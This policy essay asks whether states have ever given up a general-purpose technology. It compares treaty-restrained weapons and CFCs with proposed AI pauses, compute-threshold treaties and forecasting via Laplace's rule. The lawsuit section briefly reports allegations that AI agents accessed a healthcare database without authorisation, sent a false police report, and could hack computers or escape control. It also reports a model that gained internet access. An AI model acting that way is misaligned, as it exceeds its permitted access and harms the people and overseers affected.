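Most technologies that states have renounced by treaty are weapons with one narrow purpose, while advanced AI could serve almost any purpose. Defenders of the no-precedent claim therefore argue that those weapons are no guide to AI. This follows only if the weapons were easy to give up because their purpose was narrow. One way to check is to compare four kinds of weapon with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals that AI Impacts lists as a plausible case of restraint but has not investigated.

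| Technology | Uses | Economic value | Substitutes | What restrained it | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A few military missions | None | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Soviet programme, 1975 to at least 1992 |
| Blinding laser weapons | One | Minor arms sales | Guns, and lasers that dazzle temporarily | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | None confirmed; allegations against China |
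| Weather modification in war | A few | None in war; modest in civilian use | Bombing | Environmental modification treaty, 1977 | None known |
| Radiological weapons | One or two | None | Nuclear and chemical weapons | No treaty; states lost interest | No treaty to violate; no use in war |
| CFCs | Many, in several industries | Large | Early for spray cans; by the mid-1990s for most other uses | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Smuggling in the 1990s; illegal production in China in the 2010s |

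### What states lost by giving up the weapons

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Three states tested them repeatedly and then decided not to deploy them, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020). In *Death Dust*, Kaplan interviewed three researchers who attribute these decisions to technical difficulties, low military value compared with nuclear and chemical weapons, and little fear of the other side's programme. The Americans chose the isotope tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity in about 115 days, so a stockpile would have lost nearly nine tenths of it within a year. A joint American and Soviet attempt at a treaty failed, but by then neither side had much interest in the weapon.

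Weather modification was also disappointing. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route. Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* puts the cost at $21.6 million and reports a Pentagon estimate that rainfall was sometimes 30 per cent above average. Yet supplies kept moving south, according to Mandala Projects. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) reviewed studies that estimated the extra rain or snow from seeding at between 0 and 20 per cent, so the Pentagon's estimate may have been too high.

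The usefulness of biological weapons was also in doubt. In 1972, they were commonly believed not to be useful because they might harm the attacker's own side, according to Oman Observer's *Artificial intelligence and national security*. The United States had already announced the end of its programme in November 1969 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*), but it kept its nuclear weapons.

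Blinding lasers were a more serious prospect. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes two that were almost ready for manufacture and sale in 1995. A Chinese company's sales leaflet advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was due to receive a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban only three weeks before the conference that adopted one, after pressure from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress. But armies still had guns and could still use lasers to dazzle people. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* reports that China has used dazzlers against American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, has alleged that China also equips its forces with lasers that break the ban.

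These weapons count as narrow partly because of where one draws the boundary. Biological weapons are a branch of biotechnology, and blinding lasers are a branch of laser technology, which Bekar and colleagues think has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Contrasting blinding lasers with AI therefore means comparing a branch with a whole technology.

### Nuclear weapons and CFCs

A narrow purpose is not enough to make a technology easy to give up. Radiological weapons were given up, but nine states have nuclear weapons, which also have little use except to destroy things or threaten to. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all.

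Most other states have done without nuclear weapons, and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 has 191 members, according to the Oman Observer. But many of the states best able to build a bomb had a partial substitute, such as the American protection that Germany and Japan rely on. Most of the states that kept their weapons saw no other way to get the same security.

CFCs had many uses, but governments phased them out. Chemists working for General Motors developed them around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam insulation, and to clean circuit boards. By the mid-1980s the world was making about a million tonnes a year.

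In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere, with exemptions for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

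Existing substitutes only partly explain why governments acted against CFCs. Makers of spray cans had alternatives in the 1970s, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. But factories began producing HFC-134a, the main replacement for refrigerators and car air conditioners, in commercial quantities only around 1990. Chemical companies had known of it for years but had little reason to build plants for a more expensive product until the law guaranteed a market. Governments therefore agreed to the first cuts when they could expect substitutes, and to the full phase-out as the substitutes arrived.

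CFCs show that a widely used technology can be given up. They are a weaker precedent for giving up a general-purpose technology, because they were only one ingredient in cooling and manufacturing, and refrigeration continued without them. Few later inventions depended on CFCs the way thousands depend on electricity.

### An advantage that nothing else provides

Nuclear weapons and CFCs both fit a different explanation, which is that states keep a technology when it gives them a large advantage they cannot get another way. Barnett and colleagues argue something similar when they say the true test is a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities". Their argument therefore depends on whether AI is irreplaceable, not on whether it is a general-purpose technology.

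A simple sum shows how the two properties differ. Let *v* be the value of one use of a technology and *s* the value of the best alternative for that use. The cost of giving the technology up is the total over all its uses:

*L* = (*v*₁ − *s*₁) + (*v*₂ − *s*₂) + … + (*v*ₙ − *s*ₙ)

Nuclear weapons have little more than one use, but giving them up makes an enormous difference to it. CFCs had many uses, and once substitutes arrived, giving them up made little difference to most of those uses.

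The calculation also explains why technologies with many uses are often irreplaceable. Suppose each use of a technology independently has a 95 per cent chance of having an adequate substitute. A technology with one use then has a 95 per cent chance of being fully replaceable, but one with twenty uses has only a 36 per cent chance. A ban can sometimes avoid this problem by exempting uses that have no adequate substitute, as the CFC phase-out did with inhalers.

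A treaty can reduce the part of *L* that comes from falling behind rivals, but it cannot make up for a medicine that nobody invents because everyone has given up the technology behind it. Giving up advanced AI might involve both kinds of loss.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. All five technologies in the table were included because somebody restrained them, and nuclear weapons are the only contrasting case. Blinding lasers are the case least open to hindsight bias, because the Pentagon stated what it needed before the ban. In a September 1995 announcement, it called laser systems "absolutely vital" for tasks such as targeting and range-finding, and accepted a ban only on weapons designed to blind people permanently.

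Whether AI has substitutes depends on the system. Today's models still have substitutes for much of what they do, but a system better than humans at nearly all intellectual work would have none if it worked as its promoters hope.

### How generality makes a ban harder

Generality is still part of the explanation, because a technology with many uses has many defenders. Most of the governments that supported a ban on blinding lasers wanted wording that protected ordinary military lasers, and France and Britain worried that a soldier who blinded someone by accident might be accused of wrongdoing. The final text protects ordinary military uses of lasers.

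The weather treaty is also narrow. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* explains that the treaty prohibits only hostile techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and that attempts to remove this condition failed. Civilian cloud seeding continues, and GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) reports that agencies in nine American states spent or planned to spend at least $20 million on it in 2024. In both treaties, the technology's other uses helped to narrow the ban but did not prevent it. Radiological weapons had few defenders. By 1958 their senior Soviet advocates were gone, and the programme faded.

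Harmless uses can also hide harmful ones, as they did in the Soviet biological programme. Britain's draft of the 1972 convention included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Several plants could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The United States and Britain did not formally ask Moscow to stop until 1990, after the director of a major research facility had defected.

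The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons even though it already had a substitute in its vast nuclear arsenal. The United States did not restart its own programme in response, which suggests that other countries can keep forgoing a weapon after one large violation if they see little to gain from it.

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe tested how these problems affect arms control more widely. They rated 24 military technologies on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and on how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. They adapted the second measure from research on general-purpose technologies.

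States reached at least some limits on all sixteen technologies that were widely used in the military sector, the civilian sector or both, and whose military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart, though in three cases victors imposed the limits on a defeated enemy. Battleships, for example, have heavy armour and large guns that cargo ships lack, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Most of the agreements across the sixteen technologies capped or regulated weapons rather than abolishing them.

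Where a technology was widely used and its military uses were hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, agreement nearly always failed. Of the five technologies in that group, only biotechnology came under a treaty, which the Soviet Union broke. Satellites came to fit this description as they improved. In 1967 the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because satellites did only a few things and their purposes were easy to identify. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because inspections would have revealed too many other secrets.

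Wide use is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when it is hard to tell what a technology is being used for. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its uses to be hard to tell apart, and they call the challenges of controlling it insurmountable. They recommend rules on how states behave instead of limits on what states possess.

This reasoning is strongest against a ban on military AI that still allows civilian AI. A ban on training any model above a certain size would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. The Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way. It counted each country's production of ozone-depleting chemicals plus imports minus exports, regardless of who bought them, so officials could monitor chemical plants and ports without inspecting millions of refrigerators. But even under a general limit on training, inspectors in a data centre might still learn military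 or commercial secrets.

### Chips, costs and shared danger

Some features of frontier AI make it easier to restrain than the technologies in the table. A few governments could cut off the supply of chips it depends on, but nobody can do the same with bacteria, which grow in ordinary laboratory and industrial equipment.

However, chips are harder to control than nuclear fuel. Large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for reactors and bombs, and a government can restrict uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. AI chips also run scientific simulations and the chatbots people already use. Controls strict enough to stop secret training would therefore affect many harmless users, who would have reason to object.

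Training is also expensive. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and few organisations can spend that much unnoticed. But better algorithms reduce the cost of training a comparable model. If they keep halving it every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years. A pause might slow those improvements, since researchers test many of them on large computers, but it would probably not stop them. A finished model is also cheap to copy, while each new nuclear weapon needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium.

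The third advantage is that the harm could fall on the developer, so a government that believes this has less reason to cheat. Fear that a weapon would rebound on its user may have helped the ban on biological weapons. But that fear did not deter the Soviet leadership, even though Soviet delivery systems could reach nearby Europe and China but not the continental United States.

Governments acted on CFCs before they had complete proof, signing the Montreal Protocol about two weeks before an Antarctic expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine from the chemicals was destroying ozone. But scientists had already measured the thinning of the ozone layer, and nobody expected to profit from the damage. By contrast, the AI models that critics fear are the most capable ones, which developers also expect to be the most profitable, and experts still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe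 is.

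## What a pause on frontier AI would and would not forgo

The no-precedent claim is about giving up a whole technology, but most proposals for a pause are narrower. The best-known proposals are an open letter and a later statement on superintelligence, both from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology; a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and a lawsuit by Public Citizen and three other American nonprofits.

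| Proposal | What stops | What continues | For how long | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Existing products and other AI research | At least six months | The end of the period, ideally with shared safety rules in place |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | AI tools | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
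| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research on better general methods and AI chips | Existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | No fixed term, possibly decades | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | New or more capable models at five American companies | Probably existing models, and all work by other developers | As long as the court's order stood | A later decision by the court |

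### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signed by more than 31,000 people, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter did not call for "a pause on AI development in general". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that products already on the market could stay there and that very few companies were able to train systems that powerful. It cited the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent.

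No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI that July, and Google introduced its Gemini models in December. The institute had suspected that the companies wanted to pause but felt too much pressure from one another to do so. Even if they had all paused as the letter asked, they would have given up only about six months of progress.

In October 2025 the institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute said that it still wanted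 people to have AI tools and that these could help solve pressing problems. But the statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or how an inspector could tell that a model in training would become superintelligent.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules that governments could use to enforce such a prohibition. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

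Under the 2025 draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. Officials could allow larger runs for purposes they considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

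The treaty would also restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose models, ways to train them on scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and advances in making such chips. Funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research would also be illegal. Researchers could still work on AI for drug discovery, climate modelling or industrial robots, provided their work did not advance general abilities.

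The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success with alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They would also want agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change, so either could keep the restrictions in force. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

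Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and that it "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court on 12 November. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a narrower request, for a ban on more capable systems and on AI that conducts or directs research into them. That ban would still let a company replace an old model with a cheaper one of equal ability.

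The plaintiffs argue that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering the public. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their objection that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This objection is close to a reply to Barnett and colleagues.

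Many of the harms they describe came from models that already exist, which a freeze on new models would leave in use. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, for example, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. A judge who accepted those claims might restrict products already on sale, which neither the 2023 letter nor the draft treaty sets out to do.

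An order would bind only the five companies, so Chinese developers could continue. Two other requests target only OpenAI. In September Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sought to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. No court had granted any of these requests by mid-November.

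### OpenAI's own halts

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without a treaty or a court order. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training has since resumed without live internet access.

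These halts were too short and partial to count as forgoing anything. They show that a company can interrupt expensive training when something goes wrong, but they reveal little about whether it would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

A joint pause might solve that problem, but it carries a legal risk in the United States. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit in which chatbot subscribers argue that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Without such an exemption, or a law requiring them to stop, companies may hesitate to agree to the kind of pause the 2023 letter proposed.

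### How a limit on training compute works

Regulators would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Regulators can, however, estimate how much computation the training will take. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats thresholds on training computation as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds.

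For a language model, a common estimate of the operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

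The leading American companies no longer publish these numbers, but two openly released models fall on either side of the treaty's limit.

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Operations | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

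DeepSeek could have met the limit by stopping training after about 4.5 trillion tokens, but its model would have been weaker. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit of 10²⁴. The treaty would therefore also ban new training runs well below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models whose training had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but a new company could not use that much computing to train a rival.

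Inspectors can check a developer's estimate of the operations used in training by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the training time. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a well-run project might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Two thousand would pass 10²⁴ in six days, and a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips would reach it in about two months.

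Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Sales records would help to locate the clusters, since few companies make the chips. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

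Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. They could measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. Chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so if the cables between them are slow enough, they can serve an old model but cannot efficiently train a big new one. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take another two to five years to develop.

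Experts disagree about whether a threshold should also count the computing that developers use to refine a finished model or to run it. A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them, and a limit on training alone does not restrict how long it can run.

### Why a pause resembles closing a branch

The evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology comes from machine learning in general and from models already in use. People would keep both under the 2023 letter or the draft treaty. Most firms that use AI use it only lightly, so its use could keep spreading for years without more capable models. Developers could also keep building software around existing models, and Eloundou and her colleagues found that most of the potential to speed up work comes from such software.

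Some of the most valuable AI doesn't need frontier training. DeepMind trained the 2021 version of AlphaFold with fewer than 10²² operations, so the treaty would not even have required anyone to report the training run.

If a pause prevented the next AI model, the best alternative would often be the current one. People would then lose little when drafting letters, but a lot on any task that only the next model could do.

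On this view, the closest precedents for a pause are heritable genome editing and most genetically modified crops in Europe. The lack of a precedent for giving up electricity has little bearing on a pause that leaves today's AI in use.

### Why the branch may be hard to separate

One branch of a technology can end up providing most of its value. If governments in 1800 had banned steam engines that worked above atmospheric pressure, every mine pump and cotton mill could have kept its engine, but nobody could have built a practical locomotive. Similarly, a permanent limit at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have preserved chatbots but excluded the models behind today's best coding agents. If AI's promoters are right about its future, most of its benefits will come from models that nobody has trained yet. The benefits that a long pause would forgo are therefore as uncertain as the forecasts for those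 models.

Better algorithms cause a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall to a third each year. If that continued during a pause, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4's estimated total. To hold ability constant, officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and in a little over four years it would reach 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

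Progress would probably slow during a pause, but nobody knows by how much, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

The treaty would therefore ban the research, which takes it well beyond large training runs. Officials would keep track of people who had worked on restricted topics, interview some of them and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The limits on hardware research might affect even more people. Manufacturers use some of the same processes for AI chips and phone chips, so a ban on better ways of making AI chips would probably slow other kinds of computing. If the ban lasted for decades, it could amount to a durable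 slowing of computing, which is on even the shortest list of general-purpose technologies.

A pause may also have to restrict existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote their plan for the models of 2025, which they thought could do little to help build superintelligence. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. The plaintiffs in San Francisco already want to stop AI systems from conducting research into more capable ones. The later a pause begins, the harder it becomes to restrict frontier development without also restricting models that people use every day.

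### When a pause becomes giving the technology up

A six-month pause does not forgo a technology, because everyone expects the work to resume. An open-ended ban on superintelligence forgoes only systems that nobody has built, for as long as the ban holds. If it lasted twenty years, it would count as durably slowing a branch of AI.

The restriction would begin to resemble giving up AI as a general-purpose technology if it reached the models and methods that people already depend on. Several developments would show that this was happening:

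- Governments withdraw existing models, or let them fall out of use by refusing to allow updates.
- Officials lower the training limit until hospitals and engineers can no longer develop specialised models without permission that they seldom get.
- Restrictions on AI chips hold back computing in general.
- The conditions for lifting the ban become impossible to meet, or one government refuses to accept that they have been met.

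The last of these could happen without anyone deciding to make a pause permanent. European governments said in 1999 that they were only waiting for stricter rules on genetically modified crops, but farmers there are still allowed to grow only one. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments ended within months, partly because biologists could study the danger in weakened bacteria. AI researchers can similarly study weaker models, but they disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence from them, and the only direct test would be to build a superintelligent system.

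## How far the missing precedent should move a forecast

People who cite the no-precedent claim usually mean that the chance of a successful pause is close to zero. The simplest check is the rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of something that has not happened yet.

### Laplace's rule

Suppose that the world gives up each general-purpose technology with the same unknown probability *p*, and that before looking at any cases we think every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the world then keeps *n* technologies and gives up none, high values of *p* become implausible, because such a record has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging *p* over the values that remain plausible gives the probability that the world gives up the next one:

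*P* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace applies the rule to sunrises in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). After 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow.

With the three technologies on the short list (steam, electricity and information technology), the rule gives 1/5, or 20 per cent. With the 24 in *Economic Transformations*, it gives 1/26, or about 4 per cent. The value of *p* could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) and a record with no exceptions would still have a one in twenty chance of occurring. This upper bound is 63 per cent for three technologies and 12 per cent for 24.

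The choice of list therefore changes the answer fivefold, from 4 per cent on the long list to 20 per cent on the short one. The claim is easiest to defend against counterexamples on the short list, but a 20 per cent chance of an exception is far from hopeless. The long list gives 4 per cent if only worldwide abandonment counts as an exception. If a restriction of twenty years in one place is enough, ocean ships and cars are both exceptions. The general rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *s* exceptions, then gives 3/26, or about 12 per cent.

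### A starting point of 50 per cent

With no cases, *n* is zero and the rule gives 50 per cent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes the odd result that in 2003 the rule would have given the Gherkin, a new London office tower, an even chance of collapsing within a year. The record here is very short, at three technologies, and Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does worst with a short record when there was already reason to expect a long wait.

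The usual fix is to choose a more sensible starting probability, 1/*M*, which becomes 1/(*n* + *M*) after *n* cases. Laplace's rule sets *M* = 2.

| Probability before any cases | After 3 technologies | After 24 technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Someone who starts at 1 in 100 learns almost nothing from either list. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* used this method in 2021 to forecast the arrival of AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, and the starting probability again made more difference than any other input. Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance by 2036. Davidson's central estimate was 8 per cent, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 per cent.

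The unit of counting is another arbitrary choice. If we count years instead of technologies, the chance of an exception in the next *m* years, after *n* years without one, is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next twenty years, this gives 6 per cent if we count from Newcomen's engine of 1712, 12 per cent from Edison's power station of 1882, and 26 per cent from 1971, which Jovanovic and Rousseau take as the start of the information technology era. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* recommends averaging over several plausible start dates, which here gives about 15 per cent.

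The rule also treats every case as a toss of the same coin. Laplace warned that if somebody changes the coin at each toss, past tosses don't help predict future ones. Field's doubt that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common raises the same problem. Laplace added that the odds on tomorrow's sunrise are far higher for a person who knows what causes it. The corresponding cause here would be the competitive advantage that Barnett and colleagues describe. Their argument depends mainly on whether they are right about that advantage, because the count of past cases adds little if they are right and is too small to support the argument if they are wrong.

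### Counting attempts instead of technologies

A worse problem with the denominator is that it includes writing, the waterwheel and electricity, which nobody tried to eliminate. Counting them as failed attempts is like counting patients who never took a drug as evidence that it doesn't work. Their survival is little evidence of what would happen if the main powers tried to stop a technology.

Suppose one theory holds that a serious, coordinated attempt to stop a general-purpose technology succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and another holds that it never succeeds. A person who finds the two theories equally likely starts by giving the next attempt a 10 per cent chance of success. Each failure then makes the second theory more likely.

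| Failed attempts | Probability of no success if each had a 20% chance | Belief left in the 20% theory | Forecast for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 39% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 34% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10% | 2% |
| 24 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

How far the forecast moves depends heavily on how many attempts there were. It falls a hundredfold if all 24 technologies on the long list count as failed attempts, and does not change if there were no attempts.

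### Aircraft in 1932 and atomic energy in 1946

The aeroplane is on the long list, and governments once discussed taking control of it worldwide. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, many delegates wanted to limit or abolish air forces, but airliners made this difficult. According to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation’s Proposals* (1932), a civil aircraft could be made a military one just by placing weapons on it, so France proposed to internationalise civil air transport. That November the British minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. *World police for world peace* (2009) describes him as speaking favourably, "if not very hopefully", of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

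Britain took up the idea in Geneva in February 1933. *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report of the debate, quotes Anthony Eden warning of "stark tragedy" if air development went unregulated. The American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made the proposed control neither feasible nor desirable. A committee of 18 powers was to work out whether control could be "universally applied", according to *Air Control Plans*, another report from that month. An industry federation had already objected that countries outside the rules would take the lead in aviation, according to the New Zealand newspaper Hokitika Guardian (1932). Germany left the conference that October, and the talks ended without an agreement.

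The other candidate is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have controlled atomic energy from uranium mining onwards, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt". The Soviet Union would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in exchange for what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls a "pinky promise" of American disarmament. The Soviet Union demanded changes, and negotiations continued until it tested its own bomb in 1949.

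Neither plan would have given up the technology. Airliners would have kept flying under international control, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the aim of the atomic proposals as preventing destructive uses while sharing the benefits broadly. It is also disputed whether nuclear energy is a general-purpose technology. A strict count of worldwide attempts to give up a general-purpose technology is therefore zero, and a generous one is two. Even if a thorough search found a few more, the forecast in the example would fall only from 10 per cent to perhaps 7 or 8.

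The 10 per cent was an assumption to begin with, so this is no reason for optimism. With no attempts on record, Laplace's rule returns its starting value of 50 per cent, and the upper bound is 100 per cent. Both plans failed before anyone signed them, so they provide no evidence about whether states would keep such an agreement. That depends partly on how closely the states' decisions are linked.

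### Why so few people tried

A defender of the no-precedent claim can reply that the lack of attempts is evidence too. For the world to forgo a technology, somebody has to make a serious attempt and the attempt has to succeed:

*P*(forgo) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(success if attempted)

Adding nuclear energy to the long list makes 25 technologies, with two attempts to give one up. The general form of Laplace's rule then gives a 3/27, or 11 per cent, chance of an attempt to give up the next one. Multiplying this by an 8 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds gives a less than 1 per cent chance that the next technology is given up.

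The reply is good if the technologies' value is why nobody tried to stop them. Maas sets out the reasoning in his Verfassungsblog essay, though he thinks it may be too pessimistic. A state with much to gain will not hold back alone, and a joint ban on a valuable, fast-moving technology is hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. If that is why nobody tried to stop steam, an attempt to stop something more valuable should be even less likely.

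But perhaps people never tried to give up steam or electricity because few saw either as a danger to the world. The two partial attempts suggest that fear matters a good deal, since both concerned technologies that could destroy cities. *International Control of Powerful Technology* reports that radical control schemes can win broad support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that transformative technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, even if most fail. Value and rivalry seem to have done more to defeat the two plans than to stop people from proposing them.

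Forecasters can judge the chance of a serious attempt to forgo advanced AI from current events instead of inferring it from the history of earlier technologies such as waterwheels. Campaigners have drafted a treaty, and the heads of rival companies have called for a slowdown. A forecaster who already thinks an attempt likely should not multiply by the 11 per cent historical rate of attempts, and needs only the chance of success, on which the record offers very little evidence.

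### Choosing the reference class

AI also belongs to classes other than general-purpose technologies, including dangerous technologies, among which restraint has been more common. Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that restraint has been more common than one would expect from rational self-interest, but he hand-picked his cases, so they cannot show how often restraint occurs.

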